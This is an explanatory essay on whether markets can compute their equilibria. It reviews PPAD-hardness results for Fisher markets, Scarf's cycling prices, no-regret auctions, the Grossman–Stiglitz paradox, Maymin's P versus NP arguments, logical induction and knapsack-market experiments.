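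A market arrives at its prices through a sequence of bids, trades and price changes, which a computer could in principle simulate. So if no fast method can find the equilibrium, the market can't reach it quickly either. The computer scientist Kamal Jain said that if a laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. Philip Maymin has made a related argument about share prices.

Having many people work in parallel helps a market little. Ten billion computers, each taking a billion steps a second, would need about 4,000 years to solve a problem of size 100 that takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps, and about a thousand times longer to solve one of size 110 that takes 2<sup>110</sup>.

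If the objection is right, the first welfare theorem could be true and still be of little use for understanding real economies, because it describes only the equilibrium. How widely the objection applies depends on what people want and where their money comes from. Much of the research concerns Fisher markets, in which buyers have fixed budgets to spend on a fixed supply of goods. The table draws on the reviews in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) and *Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, 2025).

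| Economy | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Fixed budgets, and each extra kilo of a good is worth as much as the last | Easy |
| Fixed budgets, and doubling a bundle doubles its value | Easy |
| A higher price for one good never reduces demand for the others | Easy |
| Fixed budgets, many goods and buyers, and the value of an extra kilo drops in steps | PPAD-complete |
| People live by selling goods and want goods in fixed proportions | PPAD-complete |

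The fourth row is surprising because its buyers are so ordinary. One example is a buyer who values the first two kilos of coffee at 3 each and any further kilo at 1. Her own problem is also easy, since she can rank the available kilos by value for money and buy down the list until her budget runs out. Yet even when every buyer can optimise this easily, the market-clearing prices may be too hard to compute.

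Deligkas, Fearnley and their co-authors prove this by building a logic circuit out of buyers. Each good stands for one bit, with a high price meaning 1 and a low price meaning 0. Suppose a buyer has 10 to spend, always buys a unit of tea first, and spends the rest on sugar. If tea costs 9, she has only 1 left for sugar, which stays cheap. If tea costs 1, she spends 9 on sugar and bids up its price. Sugar's bit is therefore the opposite of tea's. Other small groups of buyers perform other logical operations. Thousands of these groups together can encode any problem in PPAD, and the equilibrium prices give its solution.

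A real grocery market is unlikely to resemble the one constructed in the proof. But the proof shows that no argument about markets in general can establish that they find their equilibrium quickly, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

### Scarf's circling prices

Economists knew well before this research that prices could fail to reach an equilibrium that was easy to find. In 1874 Léon Walras described tâtonnement, a process in which the price of each good rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. In 1958 Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that a smooth version of this process reaches equilibrium in a class of economies that includes the third row of the table. Economists hoped it would do so in all competitive economies, until Herbert Scarf published a counterexample in 1960.

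Scarf's economy has three people and three goods, which we can call tea, milk and sugar. Each person owns one unit of one good. The owner of tea wants tea and milk in equal amounts, the owner of milk wants milk and sugar, and the owner of sugar wants sugar and tea. In equilibrium all three prices are equal and each person gets half a unit of each of the two goods they want.

Suppose instead that tea costs 2 and the others cost 1. The owner of tea has an income of 2 and can buy two thirds of a unit each of tea and milk. The owner of milk buys half a unit each of milk and sugar, and the owner of sugar buys a third of a unit each of sugar and tea. Demand for tea is exactly one unit, so its price does not change, although it is twice as high as it should be. Milk is short by a sixth of a unit, so its price rises, while a sixth of a unit of sugar is left over, so its price falls. Before long milk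 is the most expensive good, then sugar, then tea again.

This continues for ever. If each price changes in proportion to its shortage or surplus, the sum of the squared prices stays at 6 and the product of the prices stays at 2. Equal prices with the same sum of squares would each be 1.41 and have a product of 2.83, so the prices can never become equal. If they change in separate steps instead of smoothly, they spiral outwards.

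All three people choose their best bundle at every moment, so the failure comes from the way prices respond to their choices. A market can therefore fail to reach an efficient equilibrium even when everyone optimises. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later argued that the problem is more general. According to Goktas and colleagues, their result is that no rule that adjusts each price using only that good's own past prices and shortages can reach equilibrium quickly in every competitive economy.

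### When nearly clearing the market is hard too

For the market in the fourth row of the table, Deligkas, Fearnley and their co-authors prove that it is PPAD-complete even to find prices at which every good clears to within 9% of its supply. A follow-up paper extends the result to 11%. An economist might say that exact equilibrium prices are unnecessary because a kilo or two left over from 100 does little harm, but these results allow much larger errors than that.

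These results still require each buyer to get their best bundle. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, relax that requirement too, so their paper directly tests the view that near-optimal choice is close enough. They prove that for some small shortfall from the optimum, finding prices and near-optimal bundles that clear the market is still PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, proposed the conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that even finding a state in which nearly everybody has almost nothing to gain by changing their behaviour is as hard as any problem in PPAD. OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture in 2026.

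The problem becomes easy to compute if buyers can fall well short of their best affordable bundles. Garg and co-authors proved that if the goods are allocated to maximise the product of buyers' utilities, there are prices at which every market clears exactly and every buyer gets at least half the utility of the best bundle they could afford. A computer can find this allocation quickly. The allocation is also Pareto efficient, because any change that helped one buyer and hurt nobody would raise the product. So an efficient outcome with market-clearing prices does not require buyers to hold their best bundles. But the method solves one large optimisation problem for the whole market, and the theorem does not show that ordinary trading would reach this allocation.

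Similar limits apply to games, which better model markets where a few firms must guess one another's moves. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best fast method for two players guarantees an ε of about 0.31. Assuming that problems in PPAD take exponential time, Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that for some smaller ε, any method needs roughly n<sup>log n</sup> steps when each player has n options. With 1,000 options, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

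Approximation gets harder with more players. A simple method guarantees an ε of 0.9 for ten players and 0.99 for a hundred, which is almost no guarantee when payoffs cannot differ by more than 1. Deng and his co-authors prove, under the same assumption as Rubinstein, that no fast method can guarantee any fixed ε below 1 for every number of players. This holds even if a fixed share of the players may have much more to gain by switching strategy.

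The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not contradict this assumption, because the version for PPAD already allowed for speedups of that size. However, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein relied on the original hypothesis in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* to argue that an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff is hard to find. Their conclusion may still be true, but it now needs another argument.

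### What simple price rules can do

All these theorems concern the worst case, and simple price rules work well in large classes of economies. Richard Cole and Lisa Fleischer (2008) studied a market in which each seller adjusts the price of one good whenever they choose, knowing only that good's price, demand and supply. Trade continues before prices reach equilibrium, and sellers meet shortages from stock. If a higher price for one good never reduces demand for the others, prices approach equilibrium quickly. The speed depends mainly on how strongly demand reacts to prices and incomes.

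Tea and milk violate that condition, because demand for milk falls when tea becomes more expensive. Yun Kuen Cheung, Cole and Nikhil Devanur (2013) extended the results to many such goods, provided that buyers have fixed budgets. They showed that in these markets the mismatch between supply and demand equals the slope of a bowl-shaped function of the prices. Tâtonnement follows the mismatch, so it moves downhill to the bottom of the bowl, which is the equilibrium.

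Their result covers buyers who, like Scarf's three people, want goods in fixed proportions, but the two cases differ in where the buyers' money comes from. If each of Scarf's people had a fixed income of 1.33, their total income would match the value of the goods when tea costs 2 and the others cost 1.

| Where incomes come from | Tea (price 2) | Milk (price 1) | Sugar (price 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
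| Selling one's own good | clears | short by 0.17 | 0.17 left over |
| A fixed budget | 0.11 left over | short by 0.11 | short by 0.11 |

With fixed budgets, all three prices move in the right direction. In Scarf's economy, the high price of tea enriches its owner, who spends part of the money on tea, which keeps the price up.

Whether prices settle can also depend on how abruptly people react to them. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) cites a proof that price adjustment converges for a broad family of smooth preferences, but that family excludes preferences that treat goods as perfect substitutes. If someone values two brands of tea equally, a one-cent difference moves all her tea spending from one to the other, and the prices keep overshooting. *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium* (2025) notes that tâtonnement then gets only close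 to equilibrium, although computers can find the exact one quickly. Prices that are close to equilibrium could still be good enough for a grocer.

A slightly better rule, applied repeatedly, leads to equilibrium even in Scarf's example. Goktas and his co-authors add a trial step, in which sellers see what demand would be at tentative new prices and then use that demand to change the old ones. Starting from prices of 2, 1 and 1, an ordinary step leads to 2, 1.17 and 0.83. With a trial step, the sellers find that some tea would be left over at those prices, and they move to 1.93, 1.21 and 0.88 instead. The sum of the squared distances from the average price starts at 0.67. It rises to 0.72 with the ordinary step and falls to 0.57 with the trial step.

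Their proof assumes that demand doesn't change too abruptly along the path that prices take, which is hard to verify in advance. In simulations with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods, the rule reached equilibrium every time, even in economies from a PPAD-complete class, once they had searched for a suitable step size. This is good evidence that hard cases are uncommon among economies that researchers generate without trying to make them hard. It is unclear whether they are also uncommon among real economies, because nobody knows people's preferences in enough detail.

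### Trade without a common price

Robert Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, concluded instead from the hardness results that the imaginary coordinator who computes one set of prices for everyone is implausible, and that economists should model people who meet in small, temporary groups and trade whenever all of them gain. The number of steps such trading takes grows only polynomially with the number of people and goods. Goods sell at different prices in different places, the final allocation depends on who met whom, and some people become richer than others as they trade, as in the simulations by Deride and his co-authors.

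The hardness results don't apply to Axtell's process because it solves an easier problem. When goods are divisible and each extra unit is worth less than the last, it is easy to find a Pareto-efficient allocation. Giving everything to one person who wants all of it is Pareto efficient and requires no calculation. The hard part is finding an efficient allocation in which each person could buy their share with what they started with, at the same prices for everyone.

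The objection that markets cannot compute is therefore strong against the claim that economies reach competitive equilibrium, and much weaker against the claim that they exhaust the gains from trade. But economists who rely on the second claim can no longer predict prices from tastes and resources alone, or say that two people who start with equal wealth will end up equally well off.

Axtell's argument also has the limits of trading until nothing is left to gain. Somebody has to find each improving trade, and the builder who needs two neighbouring plots may never get them.

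### Bidders who learn from regret

Auctions offer a guarantee that does not require equilibrium or optimal bids. A bidder has no regret if, over many auctions, she has earned on average at least as much as she would have by repeating any single bid. She can check this against the record of past auctions, without predicting what others will do.

Suppose one unit goes to the highest bidder in every round, the winner pays her bid, and the highest value any bidder places on the unit is 10. If the bidder with that value had always bid 5, she would have earned 5 in each round where every other bid was below 5.

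1. In rounds where everybody else bid less than 5, she would have won and gained 5. In the other rounds she would have gained nothing.
2. So in every round she would have gained at least 5 minus the price that somebody actually paid. If she has no regret, her average gain is at least 5 minus the average price.
3. The other bidders gain at least zero on average, because they could always have bid nothing.
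4. The surplus is what the bidders gain plus what the seller receives. The average price cancels, and the surplus is at least 5, half of the maximum.

A more careful choice of the comparison bids raises the minimum to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos (2013) proved that this guarantee still holds when many such auctions for different goods run at the same time without coordination, as long as the goods are not worth more together than apart, which again excludes the builder.

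As with Gode and Sunder's random traders, 63% is a lower bound for the worst case, and typical markets may do much better. But bidders have to do more than follow the no-loss rule, because they must learn from experience. This is easy with one good. With 20 goods and ten possible bids for each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of bids that a bidder might regret not making. Constantinos Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2016) studied simultaneous auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. They proved that no fast method can eliminate a bidder's regret in general, even for a bidder who wants only one item, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method, which most computer scientists think very unlikely.

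They also proposed a weaker standard, which they called no-envy learning. A bidder only has to do as well as she would have by buying the best fixed set of goods at each past round's prices. Bidders can meet this standard quickly in many cases, and Syrgkanis and Tardos's efficiency guarantee still holds. If the goods have complicated overlapping uses, though, the bidder needs to be able to find the best bundle at given prices, which may itself be a hard problem, much like the household's problem of choosing within its budget.

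### A market that clears because people miss the best choice

When goods come in whole units, the budget problem is NP-hard for each person and a competitive equilibrium may not exist. In *How General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods Obtains* (2024), Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the budget problem can make an equilibrium possible. In their example, identical consumers have £2.80 each. Each values a trip to London at £1.20, a laptop at £2.40 and a designer bag at £3.00, and nobody wants a second unit of any good. There are two units of each good for every three consumers, which is just enough for everyone to have two different goods.

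Identical consumers will split evenly between the three possible pairs only if all the pairs are equally good deals. The laptop then has to cost £1.20 more than the trip, and the bag £1.80 more, so the laptop and the bag together cost £3.00 plus twice the price of the trip. Consumers with £2.80 each can't afford that pair even if the trip is free, so no equilibrium exists. If they have £3.20 each, there is an equilibrium in which the trip costs £0.10, the laptop £1.30 and the bag £1.90.

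Now suppose that consumers have £2.80 and the prices are £0.40, £1.20 and £1.60. The laptop and the bag are the best pair and together cost exactly £2.80. If everyone optimised, everyone would want that pair and nobody would want the trip, so laptops and bags would run out. But some consumers may follow a simple rule, buying whatever is the best value for money first. They would choose the trip and then the laptop.

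| How the consumer chooses | Purchase | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best value for money first | Trip and laptop | £4.80 |
| Starts with the bag, then takes the best value for money | Trip and bag | £5.00 |
| Starts with the bag and the laptop | Laptop and bag | £5.40 |

Every market clears if a third of the consumers choose in each of these ways. Bossaerts and colleagues call this a complexity compensating equilibrium. Prices make the budget problem hard enough that identical people make different choices, and those who put in more mental effort earn more. In a competitive equilibrium, identical people would be equally well off.

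To test the idea, they ran ten sessions with 180 participants in total. In each of 16 three-minute periods, a quarter of the participants were suppliers with two units of each good, which cost them nothing, and the rest were consumers with cash. Everyone traded online in a continuous double auction. In five sessions consumers had too little cash for a competitive equilibrium to exist, and in the other five they had enough.

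Prices were volatile but settled in a range where consumers could usually afford two goods and not three. Suppliers sold 90% of their units, and 69% of consumers ended a period with exactly one pair. Where a competitive equilibrium existed, prices did not converge to it, and the cheapest good sold for five to ten times its predicted price of £0.10. In every session and for both sets of values, the pair made up of the two most valuable goods was worth £0.42 to £0.84 more in the long run than the next best pair. The gap between the other two pairs was smaller and often indistinguishable from zero.

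The unequal earnings are evidence against the textbook prediction, but it is less clear that computational difficulty caused them. Three goods make only eight possible bundles, and NP-hardness concerns how a problem's difficulty grows with the number of goods. Prices moved constantly and consumers had three minutes, so they may have struggled to keep up with prices rather than to calculate the best bundle. The three pairs were about equally common (463, 523 and 495 cases), but this follows almost automatically when suppliers sell most of their goods and most consumers hold two different ones. The report's measure of how hard people thought is also just the pair they ended up with, and a consumer who got the best pair may have been quick or lucky.

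The high efficiency also does not show that the market solved a hard problem. Each good was worth the same to every consumer, so the total surplus did not depend on who got which pair. Surplus could be lost only if goods went unsold or a consumer bought a second unit of the same good, which happened with about 3% of the supply.

An experiment could separate the explanations by showing some sets of consumers the best bundle they can afford, updated on screen with every trade. The three groups should disappear and prices should change if difficulty splits the consumers, but the groups should remain if speed and luck split them.

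## Whether asset prices can reflect what nobody has worked out

In the experiment with trips, laptops and bags, consumers at least knew what each good was worth to them. Someone who buys a share has to work out what it will pay, which takes effort even when all the relevant facts are public.

A laboratory puzzle shows how much this effort matters. Urn A holds 700 blue chips and 300 green ones, and urn B holds 300 blue and 700 green. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips, of which eight are blue. *Behavioral Finance at 40* (Barberis, 2025) reports that people commonly put the chance that the chips came from urn A between 0.7 and 0.8, but the correct answer is 0.97. Each blue chip multiplies the odds in favour of urn A by 7/3 and each green chip divides them by 7/3, so four more blue chips than green make the odds about 30 to 1.

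Now suppose people can trade a ticket that pays $1 if the chips came from urn A. Everyone has seen the chips, but if everyone puts the chance at 0.75, the ticket sells for about $0.75. The price reaches $0.97 only if somebody does the calculation and has enough money to act on it.

### Why somebody has to profit from knowing more

Fama showed that prices would fully reflect information if, among other things, the information were free. Grossman and Stiglitz asked what happens when it is not, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Their paradox has four steps:

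1. Suppose that information is costly and that prices reveal everything anybody has found out.
2. Anyone can then learn it from the price for nothing.
3. People who paid for the information earn no more from trading than people who did not, so they stop paying.
4. Once nobody pays, prices have nothing to reveal. A single person who did pay would then know more than everyone else and could profit, so this situation cannot last either.

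Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a market can only settle at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices reflect only part of what informed people know, so that those people earn enough to cover the cost of getting their information.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110, and its price starts at $100. Everyone who finds out the true value trades 100 shares at the final price, and each moves that price $1 closer to the true value. If finding out costs $300, seven people will do so. The price then stops $3 short of the true value, so each earns $300 and breaks even. If an eighth person also paid to find out, all eight would lose money.

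| Cost of finding out | People who find out | Remaining error in the price |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 4 | $6 |
| $300 | 7 | $3 |
| $100 | 9 | $1 |

The example leaves out random trades, such as sales by shareholders who need cash. If only informed people moved the price, everybody could infer from a rise to $107 that the share was worth $110, and the price would jump there before anyone had earned anything. Research pays only if random trades partly hide what it finds.

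Laboratory markets sometimes come close to the paradox. *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity* (Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which each trader had a different piece of information, and prices combined the pieces so well that participants refused to pay for any of them.

The same reasoning applies to calculation. Someone who works out that the ticket is worth $0.97 gains only while it sells for less, so if the work is tiresome enough, the price will stay somewhat too low. Prices therefore cannot be exactly informationally efficient when thinking takes effort, but the error may be small when it takes little.

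### When the people who know cannot act

In textbooks, people who spot a wrong price correct it by arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive, with no capital and no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, objected that almost all real arbitrage needs capital and is typically risky. A small number of specialists do most professional arbitrage, using other people's money.

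Suppose a fund manager works out that a share selling for $80 is worth $100, and spends her clients' $80 million on a million shares. The price then falls to $70. The shares are now a better buy, since the expected gain has risen from 25% to 43%. But her clients see only a loss of 12.5% and cannot easily tell bad luck from bad judgment. If they withdraw $21 million, she has to sell 300,000 shares, which pushes the price further from $100. Arbitrage can therefore fail when prices are furthest from what assets are worth.

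*Slow Moving Capital* offers evidence for this account. It found that market frictions are of first-order importance. Without them, losses among a small group of specialists would hardly affect prices, because other investors would supply new money at once.

### Evidence from forecasts and returns

Testing whether prices are right is difficult because a test needs a model of normal returns. If shares that look cheap earn more than others, investors may have undervalued them, or the shares may carry a risk for which investors want compensation. Fama pointed out that any test of efficiency is also a test of the model.

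Some of the evidence that Barberis reviews comes from forecasts, which partly avoids this problem because forecast errors can be measured without knowing the right reward for risk. Pedro Bordalo and co-authors found that when stock analysts expect unusually fast long-term growth in company earnings, the market's later returns tend to be low and the growth forecasts tend to be predictably wrong. They also found that mistaken forecasts can account for all of the extra return on cheap shares and on the shares of small companies, and for much of several other patterns that the standard theory does not explain.

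It is less clear how the mistakes get into prices. Barberis lists as an open question whether forecasts drive prices or analysts adjust their forecasts to prices. He also cites a finding that investors' holdings respond weakly to their own beliefs, so changes in beliefs may not move enough money to affect prices much. Prices also seem to react too strongly to news about the distant future but too weakly to announcements of current earnings.

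The weak reaction may have the same cause as the answers to the urn puzzle. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber ran a similar experiment and also asked participants how sure they were. Their answers stayed too close to 50% mostly when they said they were quite unsure. Barberis thinks this could explain why share prices keep drifting in the same direction after earnings announcements. If so, prices are slow to reflect some news because investors have trouble working out what it means, even though they all have it.

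### Maymin's claim about P and NP

Grossman and Stiglitz treat research as something people can buy. Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues that some research may be too hard for anyone to do. He considers the weak form of efficiency, in which current prices reflect everything that past prices imply, and concludes that markets are probably inefficient because P probably does not equal NP.

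Maymin's argument depends on defining a trading strategy as a fixed rule that looks at the last t daily price movements, each recorded only as a rise or a fall, and gives a position. If any list of daily positions counted as a strategy, a perfect one would always exist, namely holding the asset on the days when it rose, but that list would be no use for trading tomorrow. To keep things simple, he considers only rules that either hold an asset or stay out. With t = 3 there are eight possible patterns of rises and falls, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, such rules.

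An investor wants to know whether any rule would have earned more than some critical profit K, which depends on what returns are normal and how much profit could be due to luck.

Maymin concedes that this is easy for a single asset. For each pattern, the investor adds up the price changes that followed it, then holds the asset after patterns with a positive total. The investor doesn't have to try all 256 rules, because the best choice after one pattern does not depend on the choice after another.

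The choices do affect one another when there are several assets and the investor cannot borrow. Buying one asset may leave too little money for the next. Maymin then matches the problem to the knapsack problem:

| Investor's problem | Knapsack problem |
|---|---|
| A pattern that could trigger a purchase | An item |
| The asset's price after that pattern | The item's weight |
| The return that followed | The item's value |
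| The investor's budget | The weight limit |
| The critical profit K | The total value to reach |

Since the knapsack problem is NP-complete, no fast method can always find a profitable strategy unless P = NP. Maymin reasons that if P = NP, investors can check all strategies and trade away any profits they find, but if P ≠ NP, the number of strategies will eventually exceed what all the world's computers can check.

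He also tries to show directly that an efficient market could solve hard problems. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, such as "a or b, or not c". Maymin turns this condition into an order to buy share A, buy share B or sell share C, where the first trade cancels the other two. If some way of executing all the orders guarantees a profit, traders in an efficient market ought to find it, and their trades would give the solution. Exchanges do not offer such linked orders across different shares, though Maymin expects they could in the future.

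### Is one missed strategy enough?

Maymin argues that a market with one undiscovered profitable strategy is still inefficient, in reply to the natural objection that computers can solve most knapsack problems well enough in practice. Even if investors knew that 99% of strategies did not work, many would search hard for the 1% that did.

This is a good answer to somebody who has checked 99% of the strategies, but other approximate methods can guarantee a profit close to the best possible. For the knapsack problem, fast methods guarantee at least 99% of the best possible value. If K is $1 million, such a method can miss a profitable strategy only when the best one earns between $1 million and about $1.01 million. K is itself a statistical estimate, so a miss of that size is hardly evidence against efficiency.

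The knapsack problem is also hard only when its numbers are long. A standard method finds the best choice for every budget up to the limit, considering one more item at a time. With 1,000 items and a budget of $1 million in whole dollars, this takes about a billion steps, or seconds on a laptop. The hardness proof needs prices that gain digits as the number of items grows, and share prices have only a few digits.

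Another difficulty comes from an assumption that Maymin adds late in the argument. Because a fixed window allows only a fixed number of patterns, he assumes that investors look further back as the record gets longer, for instance by always using a twentieth of it. With 1,000 days of prices, the window is 50 days and there are about 10<sup>15</sup> possible patterns, so hardly any pattern will occur twice. A rule can then recognise each day by its unique past, and one of the possible rules buys before every rise. The fixed window was supposed to exclude this useless strategy, and excluding it now would require K to be close to the largest possible profit.

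Even without these problems, a worst-case hardness result might not apply to real price histories. P = NP would not by itself make markets efficient either, since investors would still need a reason to search and money to act on what they found.

Maymin illustrates his theory with a momentum strategy, which buys shares that have recently done well and sells those that have done badly. He predicts that longer price records will hide more opportunities. The strategy lost 6.56% in 1927–40, then earned 3.65% in 1941–65 and 5.10% in 1965–89, while the main database of American share prices grew from 125,000 monthly observations to 1.75 million. This fits the prediction, but the three periods also differ in many other ways. Maymin also notes that such patterns tend to fade after researchers publish them. This is better evidence, but for the weaker claim that prices may come to reflect a pattern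 once somebody has done the work of finding it, and patterns that were flukes would fade too.

Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, argues that the computing power that would make markets informationally efficient would also let firms collude. A colluding firm whose sales fall has to work out whether a competitor broke their agreement or demand was weak, and Maymin proves that this problem is NP-hard in general. He concludes that markets can be informationally efficient or competitive but not both, and that artificial intelligence is pushing them towards collusion. But the argument needs the problem to be hard in the cases that actually arise, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. And the firms in the hardness proof have agreed on a single price and can see what everyone charges, so they could spot a price cut without any calculation.

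### Efficient for whom?

Maymin separates two claims in the efficient market hypothesis, that people find an exploitable pattern immediately and that the pattern disappears as soon as they know about it. His theorem concerns only the first. If a pattern exists that nobody can find, prices are wrong in one sense, but nobody can use the pattern to beat the market. Whether such a market counts as efficient depends on whose abilities the definition refers to.

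In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (2009), Jasmina Hasanhodzic, Andrew Lo and Emanuele Viola call a market efficient with respect to a given amount of computing time or memory if no strategy that stays within that amount can make a profit.

Suppose a price rises for two days, falls for two days, and repeats this forever. A trader who remembers only yesterday's movement cannot profit, because today's is equally likely to be a rise or a fall whichever happened yesterday. A trader who remembers the last two days can predict every movement and profit indefinitely. The market is therefore efficient for the first trader but not for the second.

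If the second trader has enough money, her trades will remove the pattern. But Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola found that traders with short memories can also create new patterns, including bubbles, and that traders with longer memories can then earn more than they could before. More calculation therefore does not always bring prices closer to efficiency for everyone.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

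In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proved a much more general result about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Each claim has a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the ticket's price serves as the claim's probability. They proved that a computer program can set the prices so that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs each day grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

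The pricing program works roughly as follows:

1. Each day it simulates a growing list of trading programs, with a limit on how much each may lose, and combines them into one large trader.
2. It looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing that day, whichever claims turn out to be true. If the trader wants to buy a ticket, the program raises the price. If the trader still wants to buy at $1, it cannot gain, because the ticket never pays more than that.
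3. The allowed gains shrink so quickly from day to day that they never add up to more than a fixed amount.
4. If one of the trading programs could gain without limit, the combined trader could too. So none of them can.

The second step requires trades to change smoothly with prices. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the tickets at once.

Suppose traders can buy tickets that each pay $1 if a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digits are so far along that nobody can compute them. If no fast program can find a pattern in these digits, the price of each ticket ends up near $0.10. Every ticket is worth either $0 or $1, so every price is wrong, but no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from the errors. In this sense prices can be efficient without reflecting the actual digits, which nobody has worked out.

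The theorem has little bearing on actual stock markets. It rules out only unlimited gains in the long run, so prices may be badly wrong for a long time. The pricing program also has to simulate the traders whose gains it limits, which takes far more computing power than any of them has and makes the program much too slow to use. Nobody in the model has to pay for that computation. In a real market, traders correct prices, and Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that they must earn something for doing so.

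### Markets in the answers to a puzzle

Karim Jamal and Shyam Sunder reported in 1996 on simulated double auctions in which trading programs used biased rules of thumb to judge an uncertain asset. Prices still came close to the Bayesian equilibrium, the price that would result if traders weighed the evidence correctly. This suggests that market prices can sometimes reflect the correct probability even when the traders haven't calculated it correctly.

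Each further chip drawn from an urn makes a probability clearer, but trying one set of items in a knapsack problem reveals little about most of the others. Bossaerts, Bowman and their co-authors therefore built a market around knapsack problems. They gave 78 students at the University of Melbourne five problems with 10 to 12 items each. Every item had its own security, which paid $1 if the item belonged to the most valuable knapsack and nothing otherwise. Participants started each problem with $25 in cash and 12 shares, and had up to 15 minutes to trade and to try out solutions on a computer. Everyone had all the information from the start.

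Participants found the best knapsack in 37.2% of attempts, ranging from 60.3% for the easiest problem to 6.4% for the hardest. At least one person in every market knew the answer, so prices could in principle have reflected it, but they did not. In one market, the security for an item outside the best knapsack traded between 25 and 95 cents and closed at 60 cents, although it paid nothing.

To measure how much information the prices contained, the researchers filled knapsacks by drawing items at random, with higher-priced items more likely to be drawn, and counted how many items were correctly included or left out. The score was 78% for the easiest problem and fell as the problems got harder, to 68%, 64%, 57% and 52%, little better than tossing a coin for each item. It depended on how many items someone had to choose cleverly before the simple rule of taking the best value per unit of weight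 would complete the solution, and the number of possible full knapsacks made no difference.

Bossaerts and colleagues also report that the prices did worse than the average participant, significantly so on three of the five problems. That comparison somewhat understates how much information the prices contained. If every correct item sold for 80 cents and every wrong one for 20, anybody could read the solution off the prices, but random draws would still often pick a wrong item. The finding that prices did worse on harder problems is more convincing, because the method was the same for every problem.

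The results fit Grossman and Stiglitz's account in other respects. Participants who found the solution earned more, averaging $8.21 per problem against $5.11 for the others. The others also learned from trading, as they were more likely to take a wrong item out of their knapsack when its security was cheap, especially if it traded heavily. An earlier experiment cited in the paper found that more people solved such problems when they could trade than when only the first to solve them won a prize.

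Standard theory suggests that a separate security for each item should work best, because traders can then express exactly what they know. In 2018 researchers proposed testing this against a single security that paid the value of the best knapsack. Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues later found in experiments (*Resource Allocation, Computational Complexity, and Market Design*, 2024) that one carefully chosen security per problem led to accurate prices and spread knowledge of the solution effectively, while the full set of securities did neither.

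A possible reason is that people can sometimes be sure of a security's minimum payoff without knowing the whole answer. Suppose a security pays the value of the best knapsack. Someone who has found a knapsack worth 500 knows that the security will pay at least 500 and can safely buy it for less. If the price rises to 520, people whose best knapsack is worth 500 have reason to keep looking. With one security per item, the same person cannot be sure what any of them will pay, because a slightly better knapsack may contain quite different items. But the experimenters knew each solution when they designed the securities, and companies that issue shares have no such answer to work from.

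## What competition does with customers who make mistakes

Firms set prices with their customers' mistakes in mind, and a firm that refuses to may lose out to its competitors. A hotel that notices its guests forgetting about the parking charge, for example, has no reason to remind them, whereas somebody who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes the price towards the right level. Economists who defend markets as approximately efficient mostly treat mistakes as noise that is small or cancels out.

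### A hotel room for $88

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, modelled firms that advertise the price of a basic product but hide the price of an extra. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Extras such as parking and phone calls cost the hotel nothing, and it can charge up to $20 for them. A guest who thinks ahead can avoid the extras, for instance by taking a taxi, but the trouble is as bad for her as losing $10. Gabaix and Laibson call such guests sophisticated and the others myopic.

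Suppose 60 of every 100 guests are myopic. Together they pay $1,200 for extras, and 100 rooms cost $10,000, so the hotel breaks even when it charges $88 for a room. Competition pushes the price down to that level, because a hotel that charged $95 would make a profit and a competitor could take its guests by charging $94. Each myopic guest pays $108 in total, while each sophisticated guest pays $88 and goes to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the extras. The hotel makes $8 on each myopic guest and loses $12 on each sophisticated one, but cannot tell them apart when they book.

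If every guest thought ahead, hiding the charge would not work. Guests would assume that a hidden price was high, so hotels with lower prices would reveal theirs. Some economists expected competition to force this disclosure even when some guests are myopic, because an honest hotel could expose the others.

Suppose a new hotel, which has to charge $100 for a room to break even, advertises free parking and warns travellers about the $20 charge elsewhere. The cheapest choice for travellers who see the advertisement is an $88 room at another hotel, plus $10 of trouble to avoid the parking charge. The advertisement costs the other hotels money and brings the honest hotel no guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. It reverses the selection argument, since competition removes the honest hotel.

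The result depends on the share of guests who are myopic. If only 40% were, hotels with hidden charges would have to charge $92 for a room. An informed guest's total cost there would be $102, so she would prefer the honest hotel. Hidden charges survive when the myopic share exceeds the cost of avoiding the extra divided by the extra's price, here 10/20, or one half.

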